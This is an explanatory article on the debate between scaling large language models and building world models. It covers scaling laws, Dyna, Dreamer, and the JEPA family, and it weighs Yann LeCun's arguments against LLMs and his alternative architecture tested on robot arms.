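# Language models or world models: how AI labs and their leaders differ on the route to advanced AI

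## What do language-model scaling and world models mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of an environment changes, usually in response to an action. Most leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build their products on LLMs. They have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power for bigger networks, more data and longer reasoning. Some researchers doubt that scaling LLMs will lead to machines that understand the physical world well enough to act in it. The best known are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs. Both build world models, but of different kinds. Google DeepMind works on both LLMs and world models.

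### Next-token prediction and scaling laws

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the network over real text and adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gave 90%. To write text, the network picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Developers could train on a large part of the internet because the text itself contains the right answers and nobody has to label it.

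The returns to doing this on a larger scale turned out to be very regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, as long as data and computing power are plentiful, the loss follows a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for three billion. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%, so halving the loss would need a network some 9,000 times larger. Loss fell along similar curves as data and computing power increased, while the network's shape (deep and narrow or shallow and wide) hardly mattered. The gains were small but predictable, so a company could estimate how much a bigger model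 would improve before paying for it.

How to divide a computing budget between model size and training data was less clear. Kaplan and colleagues advised that, given ten times the computing power, developers should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly 3.2-fold for ten times the computing power. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group using one training schedule for every run, which made a model measured partway through look worse than it would have on a schedule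 that ended at that point.

To test their conclusion, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, although the best number of tokens per parameter falls when the text is higher quality.

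One formula from Hoffmann and colleagues bears directly on the quarrel over world models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, while E stays constant because it represents the unpredictability of text itself. Scaling therefore moves a network towards perfect prediction of text. Loss curves cannot show whether a perfect predictor of text would also have to represent how cups and robots behave.

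These laws describe pretraining, but developers have since added other kinds of training. They trained models on people's ratings of answers, which turned systems that continued text into assistants. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so developers can now also scale the computing power used per question. Frontier systems also take in images and video, so "language model" is now a loose name for them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which an encoder converts a video into lists of numbers and a connector feeds these to the LLM.

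### Where world models come from

A world model follows a different rule:

next state = f(current state, action)

In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the rules of the game give f. A robot has to learn f from data, and it cannot see the state directly. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes the loop that gave "world model" its technical meaning. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives only observations, such as camera pixels. Wu and colleagues write f with probabilities, because the same push can have several outcomes, and they distinguish the true state from what the model infers about it.

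The idea of a world model is older than the technology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, so it can try out alternatives without suffering the consequences. In the same way, engineers tested designs for the liner Queen Mary on a model in a tank instead of on full-sized ships. Craik added that a model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers, and it worked because its motions combined in the same way as the components of a tide.

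Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, put the idea into a learning program. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports a test in which the program had to cross a maze of six by nine squares and received a reward only at the goal. It learned a model of what each action did in each square, and used it to practise on imaginary steps between real ones. With 100 imaginary steps for each real step, it generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Without them, each early trip added only one more step to what it had learned. Sutton also blocked the short path partway through to test the effect of an outdated model. One version of Dyna stayed stuck, while two others found the detour after about 800 steps.

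Dyna's mazes were small enough for tables, and the program always had its exact position. Neither is true when an agent works from camera images, so Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used neural networks in *World Models*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls their work an explicit homage to a design Schmidhuber had published in 1990. Their car-racing agent had a vision network that compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a latent representation of the image. A memory network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. A controller with 867 parameters, compared with 4.8 million in the other two networks combined, steered the car. When the controller used only the vision network's output, the car wobbled and scored 632 on average. Adding the memory network's internal state raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game.

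This agent did not plan ahead. It used the predictor's internal state as a better description of the present, so a world model can help without planning. In another game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and the controller then worked in the real game.

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents do the same on a much larger scale. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Dreamer needed up to 100 million steps of play to do what takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions,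 without playing the game. It learned from a fixed set of recordings and practised inside its own world model. This is attractive for robotics because a half-trained robot that practises in a real kitchen can do damage.

### Three things sold under one name

Companies and laboratories now apply the term to systems with quite different outputs.

Latent predictors, such as the memory network above, predict the list of numbers that summarises the next observation. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is the most prominent current design. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) gives the usual case for them: generating pixels is slow and produces inconsistent physics, and a model that does not generate them avoids processing irrelevant detail.

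Interactive video world models draw the scene frame by frame while a user or agent steers. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates these worlds from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Because each frame builds on earlier ones, small errors accumulate and long sequences degrade. Dreamer 4 partly fits this category, since a person can play inside its predictions in real time. Its developers countered the accumulation of errors by slightly corrupting the past frames given to the model, which makes it more robust to errors in its own output. They also judged that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions.

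Some generators, such as World Labs' Marble, output a 3D scene rather than a video. The common format is the Gaussian splat, which *Dream machine* (2026) explains as a cloud of millions of tiny semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a colour and a position. A computer can render the cloud from any angle, and a wall is still there when the viewer looks away and back. *Dream machine* treats a navigable 3D environment as the definition of a world model, which would exclude Dreamer. The older rule excludes a motionless 3D scene because it has a state but no dynamics, f. Marble also exports collision meshes, simplified surfaces that a separate physics engine can use to supply the missing dynamics.

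The types of world model overlap. *Nano World Models* (2026) describes software that turns generated video into 3D scenes, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a single model that outputs images, video and 3D.

### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a cup with a base 8 cm across stands with its centre 6 cm from the edge of a table. A robot can push it slowly towards the edge by 4 cm or by 7 cm. If the cup's weight is evenly spread, it tips once its centre passes the edge. The short push leaves the centre 2 cm inside, and the cup stands. The long push carries it 1 cm too far, and the cup falls. Each system would represent the long push differently:

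| System | What it predicts | What a robot still needs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Probable next words, such as "falls" or "tips over" | A way to turn words into movement |
| Latent predictor | The list of numbers that would summarise the camera image after the push | A goal in the same format, to compare with the prediction |
| Interactive video world model | Frames of the cup sliding, leaning and dropping | Something to judge the frames |
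| Generator of 3D scenes | The shape and position of cup and table before the push | A physics engine to compute the fall |

An LLM can do the sum correctly in words if the prompt gives the distances. With only a photograph, it has to estimate them, and so do the other systems. If a 3D generator places the cup 8 cm from the edge instead of 6, the physics engine will wrongly predict that the cup survives the long push, even though its calculation is correct for the distance it was given. World Labs lists wrong scale among the risks of generated geometry.

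To plan, a robot runs both pushes through its model before moving. If the goal is a cup standing near the edge, a robot with a latent predictor encodes a picture of that goal as numbers, predicts the numbers that would result from each push, and carries out the push whose numbers are closer to the goal's. A video model can also be used to plan, but it must also generate details that don't affect the choice, such as the grain of the wood and the shadow of the cup.

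### Three disputes in one argument

The public argument of "LLMs against world models" mixes up separate disagreements about data, the training goal and the number of systems, and a person can take different sides on each. World Labs, for example, rejects text as a sufficient basis, but its model Atlas keeps much of the LLM approach. Atlas generates what comes next from a context, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute.

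Kaplan and colleagues open their paper with the case for training on text, which is that language can express the vast majority of reasoning tasks and people have already written an enormous amount of it. World Labs answers that the statistical structure of text differs from that of space and time. Frontier LLMs now take in images too, so hardly anyone argues for training on text alone, and the harder question is where to get records of actions and their results. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) calls these records the scarcest input, because nobody can scrape robot trajectories from the web. Models may be able to learn with fewer of them, since Dreamer 4 acquired most of its knowledge from video without action labels and needed only a small labelled portion. However, its videos were of Minecraft, so every recording came from the same game with the same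 controls.

The two sides disagree about what a network should have to predict in training. Next-token training penalises an LLM for every word it fails to predict, including choices of phrasing that carry no information about the world, and pixel prediction likewise penalises a network for missing the details of leaves and ripples. Craik's tide predictor supports LeCun's side, since it forecast tides without resembling one. But using latent representations does not by itself settle the dispute, because Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network and Dreamer 4's both learned their latents by reconstructing images. When the developers of the 2023 Dreamer switched off parts of its training signal, they found that it depended mostly on its world model's unsupervised objective and much less on rewards. JEPA drops the reconstruction, and the main disagreement is over whether a network needs to reconstruct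 what it sees to learn what matters in it.

Designs also differ in whether they use one system or several. Ha and Schmidhuber kept perception, prediction and control in separate networks, whereas Dreamer 4 puts prediction and the choice of actions into one transformer, the type of network that also underlies LLMs. World Labs expects a single world model that can render, simulate and plan. An LLM can also act as its own world model by describing in words what each possible action would lead to and then scoring the descriptions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested this for agents that operate a computer. In one set-up, the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, both proposed actions and predicted their results. The predictions added little once the agents had tutorials to follow. Computer use is an easy setting for this test, though, because people have already written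 down what most of the buttons do.

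## Why does Yann LeCun think language models are a dead end?

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are useful products that will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models.

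LeCun argues that an LLM's errors pile up, that text carries too little information, that the physical world is too unpredictable for the way LLMs learn, that robots lag behind children and cats, and that LLMs cannot plan. The argument about errors is the most mathematical and has held up least well over time.

### Do small errors add up?

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the ones before it, including their own. In posts from 2023, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun let e stand for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

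P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the 1,000-token answer's chance to 37%, but a 10,000-token answer's chance is still close to zero. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require LLMs that are not autoregressive. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He called them "doomed" again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

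The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors can't be repaired. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun conceded that independence is "a very strong assumption" (*Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*). But the most important assumption is that errors can't be repaired. If that holds, and the chance of making an error never drops below some minimum, long answers fail almost every time even if errors aren't independent.

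Miranda's alternative lets the model recover. Suppose that at each token a model on the right track has a chance e of leaving it, and a model off the track has a chance r of getting back. After many tokens, the probability of being on track settles at

r / (r + e)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, that is 91%, however long the answer gets. If r is zero, it falls to zero, as in LeCun's formula. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but has not yet published the comparison.

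There are good reasons to think r is above zero. A model that reasons step by step can write 17 × 24 = 398, check it as 340 + 68, and change the answer to 408. The wrong number is still in the text, but the final answer is right. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made this point, and in the 2024 interview Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, considers this a reasonable rebuttal. However, a model can only correct a mistake it notices, so r could be high in arithmetic and close to zero in a subject where the model can't tell good answers from bad.

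### A proof of 17 million lines

The argument that errors compound should apply best to mathematics, since one false step ruins a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

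If each line counts as a single token, which is generous to LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate below one in 24 million to have even a 50% chance of writing 17 million lines without a fatal mistake. The proof's length was partly a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he let the proof grow as long as possible and that most of it was probably unnecessary. But even if the proof were one hundredth as long, the model would need an error rate below about one in 245,000 for the same chance.

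Claude did not need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects a false step and the model can try again. Take a proof of 1,000 steps in which the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of writing it correctly in one pass is about 1 in 10^301. With a checker, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 2,000. Errors then cost time, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the proof. (This assumes that every step is within the model's reach and that someone has chosen the right steps to attempt.)

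So LeCun's formula describes text generated in a single unchecked pass, and long proofs don't have to be written that way. His claim that fixing the problem would require abandoning autoregression was wrong, at least where a checker exists. He could answer that adding a checker is the "major redesign" he asked for. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes systems that generate many candidates and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs". That answer would save his argument only by limiting it to systems that the leading companies have largely stopped building, and the argument would not bear on whether their current models will fail.

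It is less clear how far the result extends beyond mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of LLMs, points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and Marcus notes that business and robotics have nothing comparable. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI, as expecting the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the method depends on being able to test the output, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested this way.

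LeCun has a better version of the argument that does not rely on the formula. Developers can train a model on common questions, which he guessed in 2024 might make up 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are endlessly varied. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that a system that seemed brilliant can produce nonsense when a question takes a form it was not trained for. This argument implies that models will answer unusual questions unreliably, at a rate researchers can measure, but not that long answers must collapse.

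### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data that a child and an LLM take in. In the Harvard lecture, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun put an LLM's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child had therefore seen about 50 times as much data.

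By 2026 LeCun was using different numbers. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI Labs, LeCun assumes one byte per second per fibre. In November 2026 an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported a version of the calculation with more text and three bytes per token.

| | March 2024 | Reported November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20–30 trillion tokens |
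| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes (he rounds to 100) |
| Both optic nerves | 20 megabytes per second | 2 megabytes per second |
| Child's total by age four | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| LeCun's conclusion | The child has seen 50 times more | The two are about equal |

The biggest change is in the estimate of the optic nerve's capacity, which is now a tenth of the 2024 figure. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* had already suggested that the 2024 figure might be ten times too high, and that the real information content was probably lower still. The totals are now about equal, so LeCun can no longer argue that LLMs have too little data. He now says that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that "just training on text" will never be enough.

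Raw bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, because so much of what we see is repetition. By LeCun's current figures, a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes. The same amount of text would be about 40 million words, or 400 novels. Some of the repetition is still useful, since a child can learn something about solid objects by seeing that the wall stays put when their head moves.

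People born blind are a harder case for LeCun because they receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. He told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to vision, so he can still argue that people need some contact with the physical world. But then the calculation about the optic nerve shows only that vision is one rich source of data among several.

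It also counts only against models trained on text alone, and frontier models are now trained on other kinds of data too. LeCun has adjusted his argument to reflect this. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs learn effectively from text, images and video, but said that they still lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). If he is right, more kinds of data won't be enough, and the problem must be how the models learn from them.

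### Why predicting words is easier than predicting video

LeCun worked on predicting video for more than a decade and says he failed for the first ten years. He blames the difference between words and pixels. An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames for anyone to do the same. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^2,466 possible versions.

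Most of the differences between those versions are also irrelevant. He told Gamble to think of a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not which way. Training on pixels penalises a network for getting the direction wrong. In the Fridman interview, he gave the example of a camera panning across a room. A model might guess that there will be a wall and a light, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. He proposes predicting an abstract summary that leaves such details out, as JEPA does. He compares this with the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature while ignoring where each molecule is.

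Part of this argument would also rule out predicting text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a page of 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible versions, far more than the little grey image. LLMs can still write a page because they predict one token at a time and never have to list every possible page. A video model can likewise build a frame in steps. Diffusion models, which LeCun describes to Manyika, start from noise and repeatedly move it closer to a realistic image, so they can produce a plausible frame without calculating the probability of every other one.

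LeCun's remaining claim is that a network that has to draw irrelevant details, such as a carpet, has less capacity for learning what matters. His groups' results support this, since they tried several kinds of generative network and got poor representations of images and video from all of them. Dreamer 4 is evidence against it, because it found diamonds in Minecraft using latents learned by reconstructing images. LeCun has not softened his position. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reported that, at a computer vision conference, he had dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem.

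### Teenagers, dishwashers and cats

LeCun said in the 2024 lecture that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes. He added that house cats can plan complicated movements, and that no machine could do these things as well, although LLMs could pass the bar exam. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, which holds that what people find easy is often hard for computers, and vice versa. LeCun made the same comparison in Seoul. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are still no "level five" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could.

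A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and why hitting a wall is dangerous. LeCun would agree, since he wants machines to have this earlier learning. But a machine that had to learn all of it from scratch would need more than 20 hours, so the comparison is weak evidence about which learning method is better.

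AI systems do better on exams than at housework, but that doesn't show how to close the gap. Robots also need good hands, touch sensors and records of movement, and a shortage of any of these would hold back a robot whatever model controlled it. World models have not produced a household robot that matches a 10-year-old either. The evidence would count against LLMs specifically if a world model succeeded on tasks where LLM-based robots with the same hardware and data kept failing.

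### Can an LLM plan?

LeCun uses "planning" to mean trying out actions in a model before carrying one out, as the robot did with the cup, but over much longer sequences. To travel from his New York office to Paris, for example, he needs to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport he must find a taxi, and to do that he must first stand up. Nobody plans the whole journey muscle by muscle, so a planner needs several levels of detail. LeCun gave this example to Fridman and said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels, and that neither LLMs nor any other AI system could plan this way.

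In his lecture slides, LeCun objected that an LLM performs a fixed number of computational steps between its input and its output, whether the question is easy or hard. That is true of a single token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs its network 10,000 times before it answers, and it can use those runs to try an approach, detect that it has failed and start again. The objection has become much weaker as developers have extended this kind of reasoning.

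LeCun has changed how he describes reasoning in LLMs. In 2024 he wrote in his slides that LLMs "do not really reason". In his conversation with Manyika he said there is "no search in a pure LLM", but accepted that a system that generates candidates and scores them is searching. He told Gamble that written reasoning is a "very, very inefficient way" of getting an LLM to approach reasoning. An inefficient method can still work, and it may work well enough if the cost keeps falling.

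LeCun still claims, as he also told Gamble, that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an LLM can predict that a cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall. A more defensible claim is that nothing in an ordinary LLM makes it check consequences before it acts. In LeCun's design, the system must predict consequences before it can choose an action, whereas an LLM may or may not do so, depending on its training and prompt. It is reasonable to worry about this when an LLM controls a robot near a person.

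### What he got wrong, and what he now grants

The record of his specific claims is mixed:

| When | What LeCun said | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: chatbots could answer this by 2023 |
| March 2024 | LLMs are not good at mathematics | Wrong, and he now counts it among their strengths |
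| March 2024 | LLMs are not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators | Wrong: using tools is now a normal part of their training |
| March 2024 | No robot can clear a table and load a dishwasher like a 10-year-old | He still said much the same in October 2026 |
| May 2026 | The industry will recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027 | Still open |

The forecast from May comes from Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). LeCun had retreated from the claim about the table by 2024, when he told Fridman that LLMs would instead fail in more complex situations they had never encountered. This newer claim is harder to refute, because whenever an LLM succeeds, he can point to a harder case.

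LeCun's biggest reversal is on mathematics. One slide in his Harvard lecture listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs do badly. Another advertised Meta's image generator with a request for a picture of a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with a robot's help. Less than three years later, a mathematician and an AI model did it. LeCun had changed his view by then. According to Nam, he said in Seoul that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable. He also said at the event that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays what people already know, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

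He also told the Seoul audience that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, whereas his 2024 slides had said that nobody could make them non-toxic or controllable. (His lack of concern about AI wiping out humanity is a separate matter. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, covers it.)

LeCun explains LLMs' success in mathematics by saying that reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols. This is plausible, but he could have given the same explanation in 2024, when he expected LLMs to be bad at mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also wasn't predictable in any ordinary sense, since mathematicians had failed to find one for over 160 years. Marcus's explanation, that every step in mathematics can be checked, fits the facts better.

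If LLMs do well at mathematics because it is made of symbols, they should remain poor at physical work. If they do well because their attempts can be checked, they should also improve at physical tasks with a clear result, such as loading plates into a dishwasher without breaking them, provided that robots can make enough attempts cheaply and safely.

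## How does LeCun's alternative work, and what has it achieved?

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun set out his alternative in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). It describes a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and carries out those with the best results. LeCun wrote that other people had already proposed almost all of the paper's ideas, so his contribution was to fit them together. His research groups have since built parts of the machine and tested them on robot arms and in simulators. These systems can slowly do short tasks such as picking up a cup, but none of them contains the whole design.

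### The six modules

LeCun divided the machine into six modules. The last column applies them to the robot that pushes a cup towards the edge of a table.

| Module | Job | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Works out where the cup is |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions | Predicts the result of a 4 cm push and a 7 cm push |
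| Cost | Gives each state a number, lower being better | Gives a fallen cup a high number |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for those with the lowest cost | Settles on the 4 cm push |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Records how the push turned out |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | Makes perception favour the cup over the wallpaper |

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the first, the intrinsic cost, by hand to register problems such as damage or a low battery. Training cannot alter it, a restriction LeCun intended to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. The second, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine can judge a state without simulating everything that would follow.

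To make a plan, the actor proposes a series of T actions, the world model works out the resulting states one after another, and the cost module adds up their costs:

total cost = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Here s[1] is the predicted state after the first action, and C is the cost. The actor changes the actions to lower the total. Every module is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, so the actor doesn't have to rely on trial and error. The machine then carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s. They traditionally wrote the equations for the world model themselves, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn them.

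Planning occupies the machine's only world model, so LeCun added a quicker mode for familiar tasks. A separate network learns to imitate the actions that planning produced, then chooses actions directly from the current state, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking through the steps.

LeCun wrote that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades", and he proposed JEPA as a way to overcome it.

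### How a JEPA learns

Take a video clip with some patches hidden. A JEPA learns from it as follows:

1. A network called the context encoder turns the visible patches, x, into a list of numbers, s_x.
2. The target encoder turns the complete clip, y, into another list, s_y.
3. A predictor guesses s_y from s_x.
4. Training measures the distance D between the guess and s_y, and adjusts the networks to make it smaller.

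The loss for one clip is

loss = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The extra input z represents information missing from the context. In LeCun's example, x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, y shows the same car a few seconds later, and z records whether it went left or right. The encoders can keep the car's position and speed and drop the trees beside the road, because the loss doesn't require the model to generate an image.

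But the network can also minimize this loss without learning anything. If both encoders output a list of zeros for every clip and the predictor always guesses zeros, the distance is always zero. Researchers call this collapse. A network that has to reconstruct the clip can't collapse this way, because it can't rebuild different clips from the same list of zeros.

One way to prevent collapse is to train the network on mismatched pairs, so that it learns to give the two items in each pair different representations. LeCun argued against this in 2022 on the grounds that the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the length of the list of numbers in each representation. He preferred to reward representations for carrying information. His groups have since tried several ways to prevent collapse.

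The V-JEPA models, which Meta built for video, use a slow copy of the context encoder as the target encoder. After each training step, the copy's parameters θ̄ become

m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

where θ stands for the current encoder's parameters. If m is 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder. Training treats the copy's output as fixed and corrects only the context encoder and predictor. Collapse would still earn a perfect score, but in practice training rarely ends up there.

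VICReg, a method from LeCun's group, instead penalizes collapse. It adds one penalty if any number in the list barely varies from one example to the next, and another if two of the numbers rise and fall together. An encoder that outputs only zeros would receive the first penalty in full.

LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, goes further and specifies the whole distribution. Its regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the representations of all the examples towards a cloud with the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian), equally wide in every direction. A single repeated point is very far from that shape. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applied the method to a model with actions, and *JEPA-x* (2026) writes out its loss, which has only two terms:

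loss = ‖predicted next latent − actual next latent‖² + β × (distance from the bell-curve shape)

The constant β sets how much the shape matters. This is simpler for developers, who have one main setting to tune and no slow copy to maintain.

*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) describes a further remedy for models that include actions. The network must work out which actions were taken between two representations, which it can't do if all its representations are the same. The paper's own model instead predicts the change in the robot's joint angles. Many series of actions can lead from one pose to another, but the change in angles between the two poses is always the same, so the network has a clearer target.

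### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Meta ran the most thorough test on real robots while LeCun was still there. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, plus a million images. The training task was to predict the representations of hidden patches.

Scaling helped modestly. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and increasing the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5. Longer training, longer clips and higher resolution brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average of 88.2%. The encoder was particularly good with movement. It also beat earlier systems at predicting what a cook would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the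 time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, a system built around an LLM.

None of this training covered the effects of a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and the robot's action. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control, including failed attempts. The team describes the videos as unlabelled because it used no task descriptions, rewards or marks for success. However, the team calculated the actions from a record of the gripper's position in each frame, which ordinary internet video lacks.

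A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, and the planner compares latents as in the example of the cup. It measures the distance between two latents by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers. If the goal's latent were (3, 5), an action with predicted result (3, 4) would score 1 and one with predicted result (7, 1) would score 8, so the planner would choose the first. Real latents have about 360,000 numbers per frame.

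The planner draws 800 random actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the best ones and draws 800 more near them. After ten rounds, the arm makes one move of at most about 13 cm, and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

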